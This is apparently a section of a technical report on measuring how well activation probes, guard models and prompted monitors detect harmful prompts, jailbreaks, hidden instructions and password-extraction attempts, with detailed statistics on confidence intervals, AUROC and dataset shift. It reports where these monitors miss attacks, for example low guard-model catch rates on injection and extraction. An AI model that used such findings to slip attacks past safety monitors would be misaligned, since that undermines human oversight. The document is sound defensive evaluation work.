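Detection on HarmBench stays low when the probe type or the language model changes. Fomin's logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B detected 42.8% of HarmBench prompts at a threshold of 0.5. A small neural network detected 44.8%, and a probe on sparse-autoencoder features detected 36.2%.

Fomin also ran the test on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe on its last layer caught 51.7% of HarmBench and 98.5% of AdvBench, compared with 42.8% and 90.8% for the smaller model. Pooled AUROC over all the held-out datasets was almost the same, at 0.910 for the larger model and 0.912 for the smaller one.

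### Probes compared with guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It takes text as input, not another model's activations, so comparing its score with a probe's shows whether a dataset is difficult in general or only for probes.

Fomin compared a probe with LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, while the probe caught 69.7%, even though it flagged more benign prompts (6.8% against 3.0%). The probe caught more jailbreaks than LlamaGuard did (71.2% against 28.9%).

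Comparing the two at the same false-positive rate is fairer. The next table does this for LlamaGuard and for Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge, which flagged 4.4% of benign prompts.

| Malicious prompts | LlamaGuard | Probe at 3.0% false positives | Prompted Llama | Probe at 4.4% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
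| Hidden instructions | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

The differences probably have more to do with training than with whether a classifier uses activations or text. Meta trained LlamaGuard to recognise harmful content in conversations. An attempt to extract a password contains no such content, so this training would do little to make LlamaGuard flag it. Fomin's probe was trained on thousands of attacks of various kinds but very few plain harmful requests. When HarmBench was held out, the only dataset of such requests left was AdvBench, which has 520 prompts.

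The ranking of detectors can also change with the false-positive rate. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, flagged 0.4% of benign prompts. It caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and every attempt at password extraction. With its threshold raised to match that false-positive rate, the probe caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks and 11.5% of the extraction attempts. The probe did better only on harmful requests, catching 45.8% to Prompt Guard 2's 36.7%.

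A prompted monitor's results depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B on hidden instructions with four prompts. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. The best of the usable prompts, which included three examples, had 46% recall at a 3.5% false-positive rate, compared with 68% recall for the probe at the same rate. A comparison that used only one prompt could have greatly understated or overstated the monitor's performance.

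Probes and monitors also make different mistakes, so combining them can help. McKenzie and colleagues sent the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B monitor and averaged its scores with the probe's. This worked as well as running the monitor on every conversation.

### A probe trained on BeaverTails itself

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained and tested a separate probe on each of three datasets. Each probe was a neural network with six layers and 12.6 million parameters, applied to the last token's activation at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

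F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Even with plenty of training data from BeaverTails, the much larger probe had an F1 of only 82.7% on that dataset (84.1% precision, 81.4% recall), compared with 99.1% on direct requests from WildJailbreak. A classifier that flags everything would have an F1 of 71% on BeaverTails, because 55% of the examples are unsafe.

Khatri and colleagues also list published results for guard models. On BeaverTails, F1 was 89.9% for BeaverDam, a guard model trained on that dataset, 86.1% for GPT-4, 84.4% for WildGuard and 71.8% for the second version of LlamaGuard. The probe scores close to some of these models and is far smaller, but it had the advantage of training on BeaverTails, so its score doesn't show how it would compare with them on a new dataset.

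ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) tests 11 guard models, some of them in two modes, on several of the same datasets. For BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the guard models also receive the answers as input.

| Dataset | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | F1 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | F1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| XSTest | F1 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| HarmBench | Recall | 0.82 | 1.00 |

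BeaverTails and ToxicChat have the lowest top scores, so they are hard for text classifiers too. On HarmBench, by contrast, every guard model flagged at least 82% of the 299 test prompts, about twice the share that Fomin's probe flagged. Those 299 prompts may exclude copyright requests, which would make the set easier, but the probe flagged at most 57% of the non-copyright requests. HarmBench's labels therefore can't be the main cause of the low probe scores. A lack of similar training data and a badly placed threshold are more likely causes.

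F1 scores for different datasets are hard to compare because F1 depends on the share of harmful examples. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Its F1 is 0.87 if 55% of examples are harmful, as in BeaverTails, but 0.65 if only 7% are, as in ToxicChat. The rarity of toxic messages therefore explains part of the low F1 on ToxicChat. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of harmful examples, so the probes' AUROC of 0.75 on ToxicChat needs another explanation.

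### Why BeaverTails and ToxicChat scores are low

Plausible explanations are wrong labels, labels that depend on the answer, the way real users write, and a weak probe. The evidence suggests different causes for the two datasets.

Wrong labels alone can't explain either score. If labels are wrong at random, the highest AUROC a perfect probe can reach is

1 − (share of wrong "harmful" labels + share of wrong "benign" labels) / 2.

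For label errors alone to lower a perfect probe's AUROC to 0.75, a quarter of the labels in each class would have to be wrong. The automatic check by Zhu and colleagues marked about 7% of BeaverTails labels as wrong, and with that error rate a perfect probe could still score 0.93. In ToxicChat, toxic messages are so rare that nearly all the benign labels must be right, so half of the "toxic" labels would have to be wrong. That is implausible because two annotators labelled the messages independently and then discussed their labels.

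Labels that depend on the answer better explain the BeaverTails scores. Sim and Park's probes had access only to the prompt, which limits the score any of them could reach. This fits their finding that neither extra layers nor larger models made much difference. It also fits the higher scores of guard models that read the answers, although F1 and AUROC aren't directly comparable.

Answer labels can't fully explain the probes' lower scores on BeaverTails, because the same probes did much better on PKU-SafeRLHF, which also labels answers. Fewer of PKU-SafeRLHF's questions may have both safe and unsafe answers, or training on the related BeaverTails data may have helped. Prompt labels can also be difficult to predict. Khatri and colleagues' probe had an F1 of only 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, which they describe as a test of prompt classification. Calculating the prompt-only ceiling for the same sample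 of BeaverTails would show how much the answers matter.

ToxicChat labels describe the user's message, so missing answers can't be the problem there. The best-supported explanation is a weak probe. The single-layer probe's AUROC averaged 0.751 over the nine models. Using fitted boundaries at all layers raised this to 0.799, and replacing the fitted boundaries with class means raised it to 0.877. The last two methods combine the layers in the same way, so the further gain of 0.078 comes from the choice of direction. The activations evidently contain much more information about toxicity than the single-layer probe used.

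The fitted boundaries may fail because of how real users write. A boundary that relies on the phrasing of red-team prompts would work badly on casual messages to a chatbot. The text classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on older toxicity datasets had a similar problem, catching only 37% of ToxicChat's toxic messages. But ToxicChat also defines harm differently from other datasets, and neither experiment separates the effect of the definition from the effect of the wording.

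One result in *AprielGuard* suggests that the definition of harmful content matters. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Counting controversial messages as unsafe lowers its F1 on ToxicChat from 0.81 to 0.63, but makes almost no difference on BeaverTails (0.85 and 0.86). ToxicChat's annotators may have tolerated many messages that a stricter standard would flag. The drop could also come partly from ToxicChat's low share of toxic messages, which makes extra false alarms reduce F1 more. A cleaner test would be to rewrite ToxicChat messages in the style of the training prompts while keeping their meaning. A rise in the probe's AUROC would show that wording was part of the problem, while a score still near 0.75 would make the difference in definitions a more likely cause.

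## Work out how much certainty the prompts give

Fomin's probe caught 171 of the 400 prompts in HarmBench, or 42.8%. If the HarmBench team had written 400 other prompts in the same way, the probe would have caught a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. Across repeated samples, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

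Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from an imaginary larger set of similar questions. ToxicChat fits this fairly well, since its messages are a random sample of what people sent to one chatbot over two weeks. HarmBench fits less well because its creators wrote its prompts. A confidence interval from HarmBench covers only further prompts of the kind they would write, and requests from real users may be quite different.

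### Recall and false-positive rate

Recall and the false-positive rate are both proportions. For a proportion p measured on n independent prompts,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error.

For HarmBench, the standard error is √(0.4275 × 0.5725/400) = 0.025, so the interval runs from about 38% to 48%. Halving its width would take four times as many prompts.

This "normal" interval goes wrong when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. If a probe catches 20 of 20 prompts, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this:

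[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

It gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 38.0% to 47.6% for HarmBench, almost the same as the normal interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's contained it close to 95% of the time. Miller recommends the normal method for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. Wilson's interval works for both small and large tests and is included in standard software, so there is little reason to use anything else for a proportion.

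Results for single categories are much less certain than the overall result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count 176 examples of child abuse and 2,772 of discrimination in the test set of BeaverTails. If a probe has 90% recall on both, the margin of error is ±4.4 percentage points for child abuse and ±1.1 for discrimination. These margins are too narrow, because the examples counted are rows, and BeaverTails has a separate row for each annotator's verdict. If all the annotators of a question-answer pair chose the same category, the 176 child abuse rows would cover only about 53 pairs, and the margin would be about ±8 points.

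Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 benign prompts, its measured rate is 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. That range corresponds to about 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms per million benign requests. If it flags 2 of 200, the rate is still 1%, but the interval widens to 0.3% to 3.6%.

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate has two sources of uncertainty, because the tester sets the threshold using a few benign prompts and then measures recall at that threshold on a sample of harmful prompts. A confidence interval that accounts only for the harmful sample treats the threshold as exactly right, so it is too narrow.

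### When a probe makes no errors

If a probe misses none of n harmful prompts, its true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Fomin's probe on sparse-autoencoder features caught all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent. If these attacks were independent, the true miss rate on attacks of this kind would be below 3/1,054, or 0.28%, with 95% confidence. The same probe missed 64% of HarmBench prompts, so the bound applies only to prompts like those in InjecAgent.

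The rule also applies to false alarms. Showing that a probe's false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 benign prompts with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

### AUROC

AUROC compares every harmful prompt with every benign one, so 200 of each give 40,000 pairs. These amount to far fewer than 40,000 independent observations, because each prompt appears in 200 pairs.

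James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on h harmful and b benign prompts,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (h × b).

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful prompts both score higher than a random benign one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than two random benign ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), so the formula depends only on A and the two sample sizes.

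If the AUROC is 0.75 with 200 prompts in each class, then Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. The standard error is 0.024, so the interval is about 0.70 to 0.80.

Adding benign prompts narrows the margin only to a limit set by the number of harmful prompts. With 200 harmful prompts, increasing the benign prompts from 200 to 2,000 reduces the margin from ±0.048 to ±0.040. On all of ToxicChat, which has about 720 toxic messages and 9,450 others, the margin would be ±0.021.

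DeLong's method, from 1988, uses the actual scores and makes no assumption about their distribution. It has three steps:

1. For each harmful prompt, calculate the share of benign prompts that score lower.
2. For each benign prompt, calculate the share of harmful prompts that score higher.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of shares by h and the variance of the second by b. Add the results and take the square root.

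Suppose four harmful prompts score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and six benign ones score 0.80, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The harmful prompts' shares are 1, 1, 5/6 and 4/6, with a variance of 0.0255. The benign prompts' shares are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.0438. The standard error is √(0.0255/4 + 0.0438/6) = 0.117, so the AUROC is 0.875 ± 0.23. Ten prompts are far too few to evaluate a probe, and here they give an impossible upper limit of 1.10.

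### The bootstrap

Some measures, such as recall at a fixed false-positive rate, have no convenient formula for their uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates it by simulating the drawing of new test sets.

Tsatsos used it on 2,474 prompts from three sources: 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, 655 toxic ones and 500 ordinary instructions. Tsatsos made each new set by randomly drawing as many prompts from each source as it originally had, with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. Tsatsos calculated the result for 1,000 such sets and discarded the 25 lowest and 25 highest results. The 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the remaining 950.

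For recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the tester should set the threshold again in every new set so that the interval includes the uncertainty about the threshold. If the tester set the threshold on separate validation data, as in leave-one-dataset-out testing, the threshold should stay fixed and the false-positive rate needs its own interval.

The bootstrap can't make up for a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals for accuracy and F1 were too narrow on small test sets. If the data contain only two false alarms, any false alarms in a new set are copies of those two prompts.

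### Two probes on the same prompts

Fomin's small neural network detected 44.8% of the HarmBench prompts, two points more than the logistic regression. If the two probes had been tested on different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.0247² + 0.0249²) = 0.035, giving a margin of error of ±6.9 points.

But both probes classified the same 400 prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Miller's formula takes this into account:

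SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r),

where r is the correlation between the two probes' results on individual prompts. If r is 0.5, the margin falls to ±4.9 points. That is still more than the difference of two points.

With yes-or-no results, one can also count the prompts on which the probes disagree. McNemar's test uses only these. If x prompts were caught by the first probe alone and y by the second alone, calculate

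(x − y)² / (x + y).

When the probes are equally good, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The neural network caught eight more prompts than the logistic regression. If the split was 24 to 16, the result is 64/40 = 1.6, which is easily due to chance. If it was 9 to 1, the result is 6.4, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. The two recall figures are the same in both cases, so anyone comparing probes should keep the results for individual prompts. (With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact test is better. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss.)

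To compare two AUROCs measured on the same prompts, the paired version of DeLong's method accounts for the correlation between them. A bootstrap also works if both probes are scored on the same resampled prompts each time.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between two models. For two probes' yes-or-no results it becomes approximately

n = 7.85 × (share of prompts on which the probes disagree) / (difference)².

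The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. If two probes disagree on 10% of prompts and their recall differs by 3 points, the test needs about 870 harmful prompts. (Miller's own example, which uses continuous scores, arrives at 969 questions for a difference of 3 points. The variances and correlation it assumes actually give 727.)

### Related prompts

All the formulas so far assume independent prompts, but BeaverTails has about 20 rows per question, with roughly six different answers and three or four verdicts on each answer. If a probe misjudges one row, it will probably misjudge others with the same question.

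The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in a sample. For groups of m examples,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of examples / design effect.

Here ρ is the correlation between the probe's results on two examples from the same group. With 20 rows per question and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A test on 30,000 rows is therefore as informative as one on about 2,860 independent examples, and the correct margin of error is √10.5 ≈ 3.2 times the one calculated by treating every row as independent.

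If the probe reads only the question and each question has one label, all 20 rows for a question are copies of a single test. The correlation is then 1, so the effective sample size is the number of questions, 1,500.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. This implies a design effect of 9.3 and, with 16 questions per passage, a correlation of about 0.54. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

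You can calculate Miller's clustered standard error directly from the results, without knowing the correlation in advance. Suppose a probe classifies five answers to each of four questions and gets 5, 5, 4 and 0 right. Its accuracy is 14/20 = 70%, so the expected number right per question is 3.5. The differences from 3.5 are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −3.5. Their squares sum to 17, so the clustered standard error is (√17)/20 = 0.21, compared with 0.10 from the ordinary formula.

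Four groups are far too few for a reliable estimate. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also produce intervals that are too narrow on small datasets. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much accuracy varies from group to group.

The only change the bootstrap needs is to draw whole groups instead of single examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

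Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. About 50 workers wrote 80% of the red-team attacks in HH-RLHF, or around 620 attacks each. If two attacks by the same worker had a correlation of 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 619 × 0.02 = 13.4, and these 31,000 attacks would give about as much certainty as 2,300 independent ones. Grouping by conversation would not account for this correlation. It is safest to group by the largest unit whose members might share errors, as long as there are enough groups.

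### The dataset is also a unit of sampling

Fomin used DeLong's method to calculate a 95% interval for the pooled AUROC, which runs from 0.911 to 0.915. Yet the same kind of probe caught 43% of the prompts in one held-out dataset and 99% in another. The narrow interval only reflects how much the AUROC would vary with new prompts from the same 17 datasets, so it can't be used to predict how well the probe would do on a new dataset.

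*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the intervals for generalised accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The same distinction applies to probes, with datasets in place of questions.

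The simplest way to estimate performance on a new dataset is to treat each held-out result as one observation. Sim and Park's single-layer probes had these AUROCs on seven held-out datasets:

0.754, 0.751, 0.870, 0.832, 0.975, 0.835, 0.880.

The mean is 0.842 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.078. For k datasets,

95% interval for the mean = mean ± t × s/√k

95% prediction interval for one new dataset = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

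The multiplier t is 2.45 for seven datasets, rather than 1.96, because seven values give only a rough estimate of s. The mean is therefore 0.842 ± 0.072, or about 0.77 to 0.91. The prediction interval is 0.842 ± 0.203, which runs from about 0.64 to the maximum of 1. On data from a new source, such a probe's ranking could be anywhere from poor to nearly perfect.

These intervals depend on several assumptions:

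- The seven datasets are like a random sample from the population that the new dataset belongs to. In fact, researchers chose them because they were public and well known.
- The seven results are independent. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are closely related, and the seven probes share most of their training data.
- AUROCs follow a normal distribution across datasets. This can't be quite right, because the calculated upper limit is 1.05.
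- The new result is also an average over nine language models, as each of the seven values is. The range for a single model would be wider.

With so few datasets, the prediction interval depends heavily on the assumed distribution, so 0.64 is not a dependable worst case. Repeating the calculation on the logarithm of A/(1 − A), which keeps the limits between 0 and 1, and then converting back gives an interval of 0.40 to 0.98. The lower limit is below chance mainly because the very high result on XSTest increases the spread on this scale.

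More prompts per dataset would hardly help. With 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts in each dataset, the standard error of a single AUROC would be about 0.024, and chance in prompt selection would account for only about a tenth of the variance between datasets. Unlimited prompts would reduce the margin for the mean only from ±0.072 to about ±0.068, whereas 20 datasets with the same spread would reduce it to ±0.036. Even with unlimited datasets, the prediction interval would be about ±0.15, because the datasets really do differ.

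### Comparing probes across datasets

Pairing results by dataset also makes comparisons between probes more precise. Sim and Park's Geometry-Lite had a mean AUROC of 0.898, with an interval that overlaps heavily with the single-layer probe's, but it did better on all seven datasets. The average difference is 0.056, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.103. This is reasonable evidence of an advantage on new datasets, although choosing the best of four multi-layer methods somewhat inflates the difference.

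A sign test counts only the datasets on which each probe wins. If two probes are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all k datasets is 2/2ᵏ, which is 12.5% for four datasets and 1.6% for seven. The test can reach the 5% level only with at least six datasets, so BeaverTails, ToxicChat, HH-RLHF and HarmBench alone aren't enough, no matter how many prompts they contain.

David and Fomin ran into this limit in *Prompted to Discriminate*. With nine datasets, the lowest possible two-sided p-value of the Wilcoxon test, a ranking test for paired results, was 0.004. They instead relied partly on a sign test over 27 combinations of three language models and nine datasets. Adding an instruction to classify the prompt raised AUROC in 22 of them, which gives a p-value below 0.001. However, the 27 results are not independent, because each dataset appears three times. If an instruction helps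 on one dataset for the same reason in all three models, that p-value is too low.

Showing that two probes are about equally good requires an equivalence test, because an ordinary significance test on a small sample will rarely find a difference even if there is one. The tester chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Using a margin of two AUROC points, David and Fomin showed that asking Llama and Gemma to classify prompts as "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking them to classify prompts as malicious or benign.

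### Overlapping training data

The results of different cross-validation rounds are related because the probes share training data, and each test example in one round is a training example in the others. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance of the average result. *Cross-validation* (2021) gives an example in which the usual estimate of the variance is too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals in that example should be about 1.6 times as wide.

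Tsatsos trained probes in eight rounds, and any two rounds shared six of their seven training groups. Tsatsos therefore calls the resulting intervals "nominal" and relies more on agreement between four model families and on a separate set of prompts. Any two of Sim and Park's leave-one-dataset-out probes likewise share five of their six training datasets, so the intervals calculated above are probably too narrow.

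Repeating the experiment with new random splits doesn't solve this. Sim and Park's in-distribution tables give the standard deviation over three random splits, which is usually below 0.01 for single-layer probes. This measures how much the result depends on the split, but all three splits use the same prompts. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) estimates the covariance that this leaves between splits, which averaging over more splits can't remove.

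*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) derives intervals that are valid for large samples if the trained classifier is sufficiently stable. This may work for ordinary cross-validation on thousands of independent prompts. It is less promising for leave-one-dataset-out, where there are only a few datasets and removing one can change the probe considerably. The practical solution is to keep one or more datasets out of the whole procedure, train a final probe on the rest and calculate the interval from the held-out prompts. Overlap between cross-validation rounds doesn't affect this interval, but it applies only to the held-out datasets.

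### Wrong labels

More prompts reduce random error but not bias. If a share e of the prompts labelled harmful are really benign, then

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × false-positive rate.

If a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and 7% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, its measured recall is 0.93 × 90% + 0.07 × 1% = 83.8%. With 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, the margin of error is ±2.3 points. With 100,000 it is ±0.2 points, but the interval is still centred on 83.8% rather than the true recall of 90%.

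Label errors distort the false-positive rate more. Of the prompts labelled benign, 7% are actually harmful, and the probe flags 90% of those. It also flags 1% of the truly benign prompts, so the measured rate is 0.93 × 1% + 0.07 × 90% = 7.2% instead of 1%.

A tester can correct for this by having experts check a random sample of labels. If they find 14 errors in 200 "harmful" labels, the estimated error rate is 7%, with a Wilson interval from 4.2% to 11.4%. Solving the equation above over that interval puts true recall between 87% and 94%. Even with a very large test set, recall is known only to within about 3.5 points unless experts check more labels. The correction assumes that the experts are right and that errors are no more common on difficult prompts, which is rarely true.

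### Many comparisons

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level will still find one about one time in twenty. Suppose a tester checks whether each of three probes has a different recall in each of the 14 BeaverTails categories than it has overall, which takes 42 tests. If there are no real differences, about two of the tests will look significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴² ≈ 88%.

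The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each test must then be significant at the 0.12% level, and the multiplier for the intervals rises from 1.96 to 3.24. The margin for the 176 examples of child abuse grows from ±4.4 to ±7.3 points.

Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the first with 5%/42, the second with 5%/41 and so on, and stops at the first that is too high. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more suitable for finding categories worth a closer look, where a few false alarms are acceptable. The tester compares the p-value in position i with 5% × i/42, finds the last one that is low enough, and reports that difference and all those before it. On average, at most about 5% of the reported differences are false.

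Unreported comparisons cause the same problem. Suppose probes on all 32 layers of a model are equally good, and a tester measures each probe's recall on HarmBench with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best-scoring layer would look about five points better than it is. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual effect is smaller. Testers can limit the problem by choosing one main comparison before running the test and treating everything else as exploratory.

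### How many prompts a test needs

The numbers below are for independent examples with correct labels. For related examples, the number needed is the independent number times the design effect. Measuring recall to within 5 points takes 385 independent prompts, or about 4,040 BeaverTails rows from some 200 questions if the design effect is 10.5.

| What the tester wants to know | Size needed |
|---|---|
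| Recall to within ±5 points, whatever its value | 385 harmful prompts |
| Recall of about 90% to within ±1 point | 3,460 harmful prompts |
| Recall of about 90% in one category to within ±5 points | 140 harmful prompts in that category, or 380 with a Bonferroni correction for 42 tests |
| A false-positive rate of about 1% to within ±0.5 points | 1,520 benign prompts |
| Whether the false-positive rate is below 1% | 300 benign prompts with no false alarms |
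| Whether the false-positive rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms |
| An AUROC of about 0.75 to within ±0.05 | 180 harmful and 180 benign prompts |
| An AUROC of about 0.75 to within ±0.02 | 1,130 harmful and 1,130 benign prompts |
| Whether recall differs by 3 points between two probes that disagree on 10% of prompts | 870 harmful prompts |
| A label error rate of about 7% to within ±2 points | 625 labels checked by experts |
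| Whether one probe is better than another on new datasets, by a sign test | 6 datasets, if the same probe wins on all of them |
| Mean AUROC on new datasets to within ±0.05, with the spread found by Sim and Park | 12 datasets |

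## Measure the shift between datasets and what it does to the probe's scores

When a probe scores badly on a new dataset, a tester will want to know how much the dataset differs from the training data and how much of the drop in score that difference explains. These need separate measurements, because datasets can differ in many ways that don't affect a probe.

### Can a classifier tell the datasets apart?

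A dataset-identity classifier takes the same activations as the probe but predicts which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one on 18 datasets. It identified the correct dataset for 89.1% of prompts using raw activations from the last layer, and for 96.6% using sparse-autoencoder features from four layers earlier. Random guessing would be correct 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest dataset would be correct about 14% of the time.

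Raw activations from that earlier layer gave 86.4% accuracy. The autoencoder computes its features from those activations, so it can't add information about the dataset. But it spreads that information over 131,072 columns instead of 4,096, which makes the information easier for a linear classifier to use. The accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the datasets.

A classifier can also tell two datasets apart with high accuracy when they are close together. If every prompt in one dataset ended with a full stop and no prompt in the other did, a classifier could separate them perfectly. In Fomin's data, a classifier can identify the datasets almost perfectly, yet the gap in similarity is modest. The average similarity between two prompts' activations was 0.751 within a dataset and 0.662 across datasets. For text embeddings, which represent the wording without using the probed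 model, the figures were 0.635 and 0.545.

It is best to compare datasets one class at a time, harmful prompts with harmful prompts and benign with benign. BeaverTails and ToxicChat have very different shares of harmful examples, so their average activations would differ even if each class had similar activations in both. Comparing within a class also lets you include single-class datasets such as HarmBench.

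### A distance between datasets

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart two datasets' average activations are, relative to how much activations normally vary:

D = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ).

Here δ is the difference between the two averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each column varies within a dataset and how the columns vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated columns have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 2 in the first column gives a distance of 2, but the same difference in the second gives only 0.2, because that column varies ten times as much.

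With 4,096 columns and 1,000 prompts, Σ has no inverse. A tester can first reduce the activations to, say, the 50 directions in which they vary most, or use a shrinkage estimate of Σ, which does have an inverse. Chance alone makes the distance positive, so the distance between two random halves of one dataset is a useful baseline.

Simpler measures can also be unreliable. When Tsatsos compared class-mean directions in a base model and its successor without rescaling the columns, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out, because a few columns with very large values dominated the result.

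A large distance need not hurt a probe, because the probe's score depends only on the activation's position along its weight vector w. Moving from one dataset to the other changes the average score by w·δ. Relative to the normal spread of the scores, the change is

w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

The Mahalanobis distance D is the largest value this can take for any w, so it gives the worst case. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) states this textbook result for the means of two classes, and the same algebra applies to the means of two datasets. A probe whose weights are unrelated to the difference between the dataset means may show no change.

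Fomin's probe is somewhat exposed to such differences. About 9.2% of its weight vector's norm lies within the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random directions. (Removing those directions made average held-out accuracy slightly worse.)

### Does any distance predict the loss?

Distances between datasets have been poor predictors of how well a probe will do. McKenzie and colleagues compared word frequencies in their training data and test datasets using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 1.77 for HH-RLHF and 0.82 for Aya Redteaming, but the probes did better on HH-RLHF, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.90. AdvBench and HarmBench are close together in activation space, yet Fomin's probe caught twice the share of prompts on AdvBench as on HarmBench.

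The same pattern appears when the language model changes. In Tsatsos's experiments, replacing a base model with a successor rotated the class-mean direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03 and didn't fall more when the rotation was larger.

Scores can also drop abruptly as the shift grows. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports on safety classifiers trained on embeddings, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. AUROC fell by less than 5% when the embeddings drifted by less than 0.01, but it was at chance at a drift of 0.028.

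A better predictor compares two probes instead of two datasets. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to detect false statements and tested each on other datasets. They also trained a second probe on each test dataset and calculated the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between the two:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

Here u and v are the probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test dataset. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset. A linear fit on these similarities explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

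Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the test on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosine similarity. They didn't test datasets of harmful prompts. The relationship was weaker when the second probe used the class-mean direction (R² = 0.79) and in simulations where the share of positive examples varied between datasets (R² = 0.84).

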